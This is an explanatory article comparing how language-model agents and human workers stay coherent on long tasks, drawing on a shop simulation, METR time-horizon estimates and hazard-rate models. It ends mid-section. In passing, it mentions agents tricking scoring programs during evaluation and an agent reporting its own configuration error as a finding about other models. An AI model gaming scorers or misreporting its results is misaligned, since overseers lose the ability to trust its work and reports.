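# How Well Language-Model Agents Stay Coherent on Long Tasks, Compared with Human Workers

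## What it means for an agent or a worker to stay coherent

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again until the task ends. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, describes coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code that can carry a job across several days and sessions. Unlike a single question, a job that long requires the agent to keep its goal, its record of the facts and its actions consistent with one another from the first step to the last. This is usually called coherence. Human workers have to meet the same requirement, so they are the obvious comparison, though there is more than one way to compare an agent with them.

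### A few turns in a small shop

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had agents run a simulated online shop, built from 98,843 real product records, for 365 simulated days. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash, a deposit of 1,000 yuan and room for 50 listings. It holds no stock. When a customer orders, the system immediately buys the item from the supplier with the shop's cash, but the shop is paid for the sale only after delivery. The agent's standing instruction is to maximize total assets, and it gets a turn every 12 simulated hours.

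The model receives text. On the morning of day 9 in one run, the text listed 19 changes to orders since the last turn: seven new, five shipped, five delivered and two paid out. It also reported 29 active listings, one price change by a supplier and a cash balance of 1,769.45 yuan. The model reads this after its instructions and the history of what it has done so far. It responds with a tool call, which is a structured text request that the surrounding software carries out. A sensible first call would look up which supplier changed which price. The result is added to the history, and the model reads it before choosing its next action. It might then raise its own selling price, or drop the product if the margin has gone, then search the catalogue for something to put in one of the 21 empty places. Each action and its result make up one step. When nothing is left to do, the agent ends its turn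 and the shop's clock moves forward.

The harness is the software that runs this loop, supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, and a year of shopkeeping produces far more than that. In the simpler of the two harnesses that Shi and colleagues used, the model gets a reminder when the history reaches 160,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model writes what matters into a memory document, and the harness then cuts the history to the latest 30,000 tokens. Replacing the earlier part of a run with a summary is called compaction. After that, a supplier's unreliability in the second week can affect the agent's decisions only if the agent made a note of it or looks up the old orders.

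Some agents decide when to save their notes and reset. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) gives a sample run in which an agent doing web research finds a value, saves it as a verified fact and requests a reset because the first step of its plan is done. After the reset, the agent starts with the original instructions and the saved notes, and continues from the second step.

### Goal, task state and plan

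Definitions of coherence differ slightly. *YC-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents run a simulated startup, defines it as staying aligned with the goal, retaining crucial facts and not collapsing into repetitive or hallucinated behavior. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, requires an agent's actions to stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan for reaching it. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, separates consistency of state from consistency of goals. Together, these definitions cover the goal, the task state and the plan. The goal is the purpose of the work. The task state is what is true of the work at a given moment: the requirements, the finished parts, the outstanding duties and the facts discovered so far. The plan is what the agent means to do next, and it should change when the state changes.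 An agent that drops a product stays coherent only if it has a reason, such as the supplier having vanished.

An agent can lose track of the task state while keeping the other two intact. On day 282 of one run, an agent built on the model Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty places on its shelf, with 83 days left. Its goal was still to maximize assets, and its plan was reasonable given the false date, since a new listing takes 14 days to reach normal traffic. It corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed, although the true length of the simulation was in its instructions. *Beyond Memory* (2026) argues more generally that access to the evidence does not by itself give an agent a coherent estimate of the current state.

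An agent can also lose its goal. In another run, an agent built on Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and it took no action on the shop in 355 of the remaining 523 turns. Its observations still reported cash, orders and listings correctly, and its inaction was consistent with having given up, but it was no longer pursuing assets. The classification is not entirely clear-cut, because the shop could have recovered and the agent's forecast was also wrong. Shi and colleagues class the case as a failure to hold the goal, which seems right.

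An invented example shows an agent failing to follow its plan more clearly than the recorded cases do. Suppose the agent writes in its memory document that it will replace a kettle if a second customer wants a refund. When the second request comes in, the agent reads it and notes it correctly, but ends its turn with the kettle still on sale. It knows the goal and has the facts, but it doesn't act on its decision. Shi and colleagues saw looser versions of this in agents that stopped following up on their earlier decisions.

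### Failures that are not incoherence

Agents fail many long tasks with all three intact. The agent may lack the skill for some step, meaning it could not do that step in isolation, even with every fact it needed. Or it may have the skill but be unreliable, succeeding at a task on one run and failing at the same task on the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each agent six times on every task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The consistent failures suggest missing skill, and the mixed results show unreliability. Either pattern could also involve a loss of coherence, because an agent could lose track at the same point on every run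 or on only some runs.

Researchers can test whether an agent failed from incoherence or from lack of skill by giving it the correct facts and seeing whether it then succeeds. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. They had one agent plan and another act, asked both to describe the current state, and used a program to compare the answers. The two agents regularly disagreed about the same facts. Supplying the relevant state information reduced the disagreement and improved the results, so at least some of the failures had not come from a lack of skill. With a method that also fed contradictions back to both agents, success on a set of grid-world tasks rose from 38.6% to 54.4%. Nearly half of the attempts still failed, either from other causes or from disagreements that the method did not correct.

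An agent can also fail through poor judgment, which from the outside can look much like losing track of the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave agents tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. In one, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. The agent misread its own result, but nothing in the account suggests that it forgot the assignment or dropped its plan.

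A mistaken idea can also be followed with great consistency. In one run of the shop, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 inferred that removing weak listings would steer customers to the remaining ones, which is false in this simulation. It kept removing them, from 47 active listings on day 54 down to three on day 322. Goal, belief and action agreed with one another for most of a year. (The instructions did warn that empty places reduce exposure, so a strict reader could count this as an error in the task state after all.)

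A run can also score low because of chance, since simulated customers arrive at random, or because of its length. When each step carries a small risk of error, some long runs will fail however well the agent keeps track. A low final score therefore cannot establish incoherence. To find incoherence, one has to check the record of the run for the point where the agent's actions stopped agreeing with its instructions, the facts it had or its own decisions.

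### Three meanings of "long"

When METR calls a task two hours long, it means that a skilled person needs about two hours to do it. This length measures the task's difficulty, not how long an agent will work on it. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, in part because they take fewer actions.

Chen and colleagues instead define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions needed to finish it. They treat that number as a property of the task, not of whoever attempts it. They also distinguish it from the size of the context window, because an agent with a small window can get through a task of many steps if its harness summarizes aggressively. Results from the shop suggest the step count is less fixed than their definition implies. To run the same 365 days in the simpler harness, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol made 7,257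 tool calls on average and agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 660. The human participants averaged 8,311.

Task length can also mean the time the agent spends running, which depends on the speed of the model and the harness. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which uses an early simulated business, reports that most runs took five to ten real hours for 2,000 messages. Simulated time can be much longer than real time. People got through the shop's whole year in five calendar days. A duty can also stay open for weeks but involve only an afternoon's work. Xu and colleagues point out that some delegated work does not end when the agent delivers, because others must approve it or later events reopen it, and the agent has to keep track of the work's state in the meantime.

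A set of independent small jobs doesn't count as one long job under any of these measures. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The problems don't depend on one another, so a thousand people could each take one and finish in an hour. METR contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Running the shop is a long task in this second sense, even though each order is trivial, because all the orders draw on the same cash and a run of refunds lowers the shop's rating, which reduces demand for every product.

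### What a worker brings

A worker's memory carries over from one day to the next, with no harness to cut it short, though it is selective and people support it with notes. The one person who played Vending-Bench wrote down suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, as an agent might. The larger difference is that a person who runs a shop for a month gets better at running shops, while the model inside an agent ordinarily stays the same throughout a run, so anything it learns has to be kept as text. Hermes, the more elaborate of the two harnesses in the shop study, tries to make up for this by periodically reviewing the run and writing lessons into a procedure. It produced a procedure in 17 of 24 runs, and the quality ranged from rules backed by evidence to collections of duplicated notes.

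Workers can also ask their colleagues for help. Most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the project. METR deliberately leaves these out of its tasks to make them fair to both people and agents. It advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. The people in such a comparison therefore work under conditions somewhat like an agent's, without much of what helps an employee stay coherent in an ordinary job.

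### Three ways to compare agents with people

The best-known method is to time people on the tasks that agents attempt. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. Unlike the other two methods, this one puts tasks that take minutes and tasks that take hours on a single scale. It does not show how well people keep their own work coherent, because the average leaves out failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the estimated pace of progress by less than 10%. Long tasks are also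 scarce. In the suite that METR (2026) released in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The shop study instead scored people and agents side by side. Three people with no experience of e-commerce ended the year with 217,610 yuan on average, and the best combination of model and harness ended with 59,460. Logs covering the whole year show that the human participants acted in every turn, and that GPT-5.6 Sol in the simpler harness acted in nearly every turn. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol finished with 40,890 yuan, and a fixed set of rules that never missed a turn finished with 24,480. Persistence was evidently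 not enough to match the human results, so the gap in money must include a good deal of commercial skill. Three people are also a small sample, and they worked through a dashboard made for human use.

A more practical test is whether an employer would accept the work. Epoch AI grades agents on the items by which it would judge an employee's work, and a score of 100% means that it could safely hand the task over. Hong and colleagues report an average of 65% for the two leading models in October 2026, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs had a person submitted them. A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard. These grades show whether the work is acceptable, but not how long a person would take to do it. A report may also be rejected because the agent lost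 track of the task or only because its charts were poorly designed. Models can meet the standard on some of Epoch's work. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

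## How success falls as tasks get longer

Agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR summarizes this decline with one number per model, called the time horizon. The number depends on which people METR timed, which tasks it gave them and what curve it fitted to the results, so any conclusion about coherence drawn from it should take the method into account.

### From timed people to a curve

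*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules worked out from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by about thirty times, by writing code for a graphics processor, takes eight hours. A program scores every attempt, so METR can only use tasks whose results a program can check.

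Typically about four people attempt each task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a very slow time raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. The agent gets the same instructions for each of its six runs, and a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cases where the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

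METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when p is 50%. The constant α is the log odds on a one-minute task, and the log odds drop by β each time the human time doubles.

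For example, METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025). METR estimates α and β from the runs and uses them to calculate the horizons, but α and β can also be calculated from the two horizons. Going from 25 minutes to 137 minutes is a factor of about 5.5, or 2.45 doublings. Over that range, the odds of success fall from four to one to even, so the log odds fall by ln 4, or 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 2.45 gives β ≈ 0.565, and α is then 0.565 × log₂(137) ≈ 4.01.

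Solving for t gives the horizons. At 50% success, log₂(t) = 4.01 / 0.565 ≈ 7.10, so t is 137 minutes. At 80%, log₂(t) = (4.01 − 1.386) / 0.565 ≈ 4.64, so t is 25 minutes. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

Each doubling of the time a task takes a human cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%, both below and above the 50% horizon. An employer who needs four successes in five would have to keep to tasks less than a fifth as long as those at the 50% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. GPT-5's curve would put it at about half a minute, but a curve fitted around the middle is unreliable at the extremes.

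The straight-line relationship between log odds and log time is also an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. On their fit, difficulty for models barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and stays close to the straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models passed through this flat range roughly between GPT-4o, at about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, so some of that increase took little improvement in the models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth over the whole period.

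### The horizon from 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the best models at about 50 minutes and estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons at 80% were about five times shorter. Those figures are now history. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes. METR then estimated the horizons again, with these results (confidence intervals in brackets):

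| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

The estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose, which makes the growth look steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The models had not changed, and METR attributes the difference mainly to the tasks, which it had chosen without a strict selection rule, and to random variation between runs.

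The next models were soon too capable for the new suite to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. When an agent can do most of the longest tasks available, its success curve crosses 50% beyond nearly all the data, so small differences in a few results move that point a long way. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

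After that, METR's assessments of the strongest models relied less on the horizon. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities from the results. METR still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) based its view of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. By November, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check. Together, these assessments leave little doubt that progress on checkable tasks continued after the old chart could no longer measure it, although none of them gives a horizon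 in hours.

### The update of November 2026

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tried to extend the measurement with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the original chart's pace as a doubling every four months and reports that the update found some abilities still growing exponentially. There is reason to expect that gains on checkable tasks will not carry over fully to work where success is difficult to define. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, and it works best where a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded.

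METR therefore included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR now rates some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Presumably a design can clear that bar without being one that METR would want to use.

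These results matter for interpreting the horizon, but they concern judgment more than task length. Scoring an argument is not obviously a long task, and a model that does it badly is judging poorly, even if it keeps track of things well. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### The people behind the hours

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of whom attended universities ranked in the world's top 100. Those who attempt the software tasks have more experience than the others. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks, accounted for 558 of these attempts, of which 286 succeeded and nearly half failed.

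METR also has the least human data on the longest tasks, which determine the horizons of recent models. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 and used an expert's estimate instead. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. A horizon of 12 hours therefore depends heavily on someone's opinion of how long a task would take.

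ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in METR's human completion times could affect its results. If the times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that lengthens every task time by the same proportion also lengthens every model's horizon by that proportion, which partly explains why the doubling time barely changes. The doubling time could still be affected if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would look shorter than they would be for others, making the recent horizons too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

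Even perfectly measured task times depend on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintain METR's own software, on a small set of real changes to that software. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long, so a job that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. A maintainer may remember earlier bugs in the same package, know where to look in the code and know whether the organization wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. Some of the hours in a "long" task therefore go into working out context that an employee already knows. The agents' results on these changes agreed with their horizons when Kwa and colleagues measured length by the contractors' times, not the maintainers'.

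Familiarity with the work may also explain part of a large gap between METR-style horizons and results from inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR horizons for recent models from their scores on a general index of model ability, then compared them with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap could come from the conversion, since METR did not measure those horizons. Naam also considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If the companies measure task length by how long employees who know the work take, the difference between contractors and maintainers would account for much of the gap, but not all of it. The rest would be consistent with METR's results on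 its less tidy tasks.

### Measuring agents against people who also fail

It seems odd to require a fixed 50% success rate from an agent when the people METR timed failed so often. Their results also fit a logistic curve, on which people succeed at about 22% of the longest tasks in the suite and, if the curve is extended, about 3% of month-long tasks. An agent that succeeded at 30% of month-long tasks would be far more reliable than those people, yet the tasks would be well beyond its 50% horizon. The alternative is to find the longest task on which an agent is still at least as reliable as people are.

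That point is where the two curves cross. If αₕ and βₕ are the constants for people, setting the two log odds equal gives:

log₂(t) = (α − αₕ) / (β − βₕ)

Recent agents are more reliable than METR's contractors on short tasks, so α is larger than αₕ. But the agents' success has usually fallen faster as tasks get longer, so β is also larger than βₕ, and people eventually overtake them. People overtook GPT-5 on tasks of about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon at the time. Both succeeded less than half the time on tasks of that length.

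The trouble arises because the denominator approaches zero as the agent's slope approaches the human slope, which moves the crossing point towards infinity. In an invented example, the agent leads by 1 on the log-odds scale at one minute. If the slopes differ by 0.1, the curves cross at 2¹⁰ minutes, or about 17 hours. If they differ by 0.05, the curves cross at 2²⁰ minutes, or about two years.

Something like this happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon against METR's human data comes out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Nobody takes that figure literally. It is so large because Opus 4.5's success fell with task length about as slowly as the contractors' did, so their curve doesn't overtake the model's at any length of practical interest. If properly motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, the model's horizon, calculated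 from the same runs, is 35.9 minutes.

METR itself has played down its human success rates, saying that the people had too little incentive to succeed. That is a serious objection to the larger figure. If a contractor gives up on a frustrating eight-hour problem because little depends on solving it, the attempt counts as a failure in the human curve but doesn't show what a determined employee could do. The human curve is also based on tasks of less than a day, so its prediction for a month-long task is an extrapolation.

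Supporters of the human-relative measure can argue that a weak human baseline is still better than a 50% threshold with no known connection to what people achieve. They can also argue that the stronger human baseline changes the projected date at which agents catch up much less than it changes the horizon, moving the date only from early to late 2026. But that date depends on fitting a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the statistical case for such a curve is sensitive to which models are left out. Comparing agents with people's actual success rates is a sound idea, but the human data are missing. The horizon estimate doesn't yet measure anything, because one assumption about motivation changes it by a factor of twelve billion.

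### What makes a longer task harder

Neither kind of horizon explains why agents do worse as tasks get longer. A task can take people a long time because there is a lot to keep track of or because the problem is hard, so a horizon reflects skill and judgment as well as coherence. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* doubts that such different kinds of difficulty can be measured in the same unit of time.

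The unit also becomes less natural for very long work. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but Cotra points out that a month-long software project usually splits into parts. If agents could handle 80-hour tasks and keep good enough records, teams of them might make progress on projects of any size, even if no single agent understood the whole project. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that tickets and design documents don't capture, and because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

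At least five explanations are possible for the decline within the range METR has measured. One is that longer tasks need more judgment. A ten-line function is easy to specify and test, but a day of programming involves design choices, and a month involves dealing with the people who want the result. The evidence for this explanation is fairly good. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Progress over time was about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones. METR has also found that agents' results drop substantially when it scores the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. In an open-ended research task, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

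Longer tasks may also require narrower expertise. Many of METR's long tasks depend on specialized experience in cryptography or machine learning. Models know a great deal about both fields, so a lack of expertise is probably not the main reason their success rates fall on METR's longer tasks, though it could matter more in other occupations. Success rates alone are not enough to determine its effect, which researchers would have to test by giving an agent only the missing expertise and seeing whether it then succeeded.

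Poor judgment and missing expertise would hold an agent back even on a task with few steps. The remaining explanations depend on the run being long. An agent may manage its time and resources badly, for instance by persisting with an approach that isn't working. This hardly matters in a five-minute task but can ruin an eight-hour experiment. The horizon data contain the outcome of each run but not how the agent spent its time, so they aren't evidence for or against this explanation.

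A more popular explanation is that each step carries a small risk of error and longer tasks have more steps. The simplest version, in which the risk is constant and every agent therefore has a half-life, doesn't fit METR's repeated runs. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on every run of every task near its horizon, all six runs would succeed or all six would fail on about 3% of the tasks. In fact, this happened on about two thirds of them. Tasks that take people the same time evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are for GPT-5, so random errors can't fully explain its failures.

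The last possible explanation is that agents get worse as a run goes on. Their training may have included few runs that long, or they may make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors in the context window, which is known as self-conditioning. But when researchers fit agents' failure rate over the course of a task, they find that it falls. This counts against a simple version of the explanation but doesn't rule it out. Agents fail early in many runs on hard tasks, so the remaining runs are mostly on tasks they can do, and the average failure rate can fall even while the risk of failure is rising within each remaining run. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know where in a run the agent failed and on what kind of task.

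## How failures build up along a task

The simplest explanation for why agents fail at long tasks is that small risks of error compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the task requires all n steps to be right, it succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 10 steps without error about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37%, and 500 steps less than 1%.

Solving for n gives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

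n = ln(s) / ln(p)

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to show how a small gain in accuracy per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of failing within 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, it reaches that point after 138 steps, and at 99.9%, after 693. The gain from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single questions, but it lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long.

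The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and impossible for the agent to repair. The last assumption fails whenever an agent notices a mistake in time. The shop agent that mistook day 285 for the end of the simulation left shelf space empty for a while, but it corrected the date and carried on. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a model computes MD5, a standard file checksum, through 196 tool calls that depend on one another. One wrong bit ruins the checksum, so a model with 99% accuracy per call would succeed about 14% of the time. The paper presents its result as evidence against such pessimistic estimates. The experimenters made the arithmetic reliable by sampling each elementary operation several times and keeping the most common answer.

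Errors are not independent, because they share causes. An agent that misreads the specification at the start will get many later steps wrong for the same reason, and an agent that lacks a skill the task needs will fail on every run. An early error can also make later ones more likely, even when the later steps are easy in themselves.

### A half-life in human minutes

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the multiplication of risks to METR's data, measuring tasks by the time a person would need instead of by steps. The model assumes that an agent that has not yet failed runs the same risk of failing in each minute of that time. This risk is called the hazard rate. When it is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task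 squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The chance is the same whether an hour's work is treated as one task or as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed.

The model has only one parameter, so unlike METR's curve, it predicts a fixed ratio between the two horizons. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's original estimates for GPT-5 were 25 and 137 minutes, a ratio of 18%, which is further from the prediction.

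The constant-hazard model fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under the model implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, though he also gave a purely statistical explanation.

### The Weibull curve and Ord's change of mind

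In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out and how long patients survive. It adds a second parameter, k, that lets the hazard change with time. Written in terms of the 50% horizon h, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1). When k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. When k is below 1, it falls over time, so the longer an attempt has lasted, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment. When k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for an ageing machine. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for METR's human participants and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord puts most of the agents' values at around 0.6.

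For a task four times as long as the horizon, k = 0.6 gives 4^0.6 ≈ 2.30, and 2^(−2.30) is about 20%. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Task length | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

If a person and an agent had the same horizon, the person's lower k would therefore mean worse results on short tasks and better results on long ones, so a lower k is not better or worse in itself. The human curve also now fits. With a horizon of an hour and a half and k = 0.37, people should succeed on about 22% of 12-hour tasks.

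This changed Ord's mind. In February, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. Adding a second parameter always improves the fit, so the better fit alone didn't persuade him. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but k had barely changed over the years.

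The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 1 minute 44 seconds. With k = 0.6, the limit drops to about six seconds. Both figures are highly uncertain because METR has little data at that end of the curve.

METR's logistic curve also fits about as well as Hamilton's Weibull curve. Hamilton compared the two on 14 language models. The Weibull fit better for seven and the logistic for the other seven, with the logistic slightly better overall. With the slope implied by GPT-5's original horizons, the logistic predicts a success rate of 76% at a quarter of the 50% horizon and 24% at four times that horizon. The Weibull with k = 0.6 predicts 74% and 20%. No realistic number of runs in the middle of the range would distinguish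 the two curves, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's.

### Do people recover better?

Hamilton takes the low human k to mean that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, perhaps because people are better at correcting errors. If so, people and agents would differ greatly in coherence. But METR's data record only whether each attempt succeeded, not when it failed. The hazard "in the fourth hour" comes from comparing success rates on three-hour and four-hour tasks, which are different tasks.

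A falling hazard can also come from mixing tasks that differ in difficulty, and METR's repeated runs showed such a mix near GPT-5's horizon. Even if each task had its own constant hazard, most runs on the hard tasks would fail early. The remaining runs would mostly be on easier tasks, so the average hazard would fall even if no agent recovered from a mistake.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that, without assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, a fitted Weibull k is only a lower limit on the k within each task. A curve with a fitted k of 0.6 could come from tasks whose own k is 0.6 or any higher number, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. The human value of 0.37 is also only a lower limit.

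Two things may push the human figure down further. Each agent's curve describes one model, but the human curve pools many contractors of different ability. As Ord pointed out in 2025, such a mixture would decay more slowly than a constant hazard implies even if each person's hazard were constant. Some of METR's contractors also gave up early. If people give up about as often on short tasks as on long ones, success drops by a similar proportion everywhere, which makes the curve flatter and lowers k. (If they mostly gave up on long tasks, the effect would go the other way.)

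The estimates for single models are also noisy. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a human-like k because its 50% horizon was much longer than its 80% horizon. Instead, its k was similar to that of other agents, while its overall hazard was similar to that of people, which Ord found puzzling. The difference between the human and agent curves is weak evidence that people recover better from their mistakes.

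### How errors lead to more errors

Scoring every step is a better way to find out whether agents get worse during a run. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that tests only execution, because the model is given both the plan and all the knowledge it needs. It gets a dictionary that lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each step it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this part of the study, had less than a 50% chance of reaching step 15 without an error.

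Compounding alone would produce a decline like that, but accuracy on the individual steps fell too. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had, so an earlier mistake did not count again. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at step 100.

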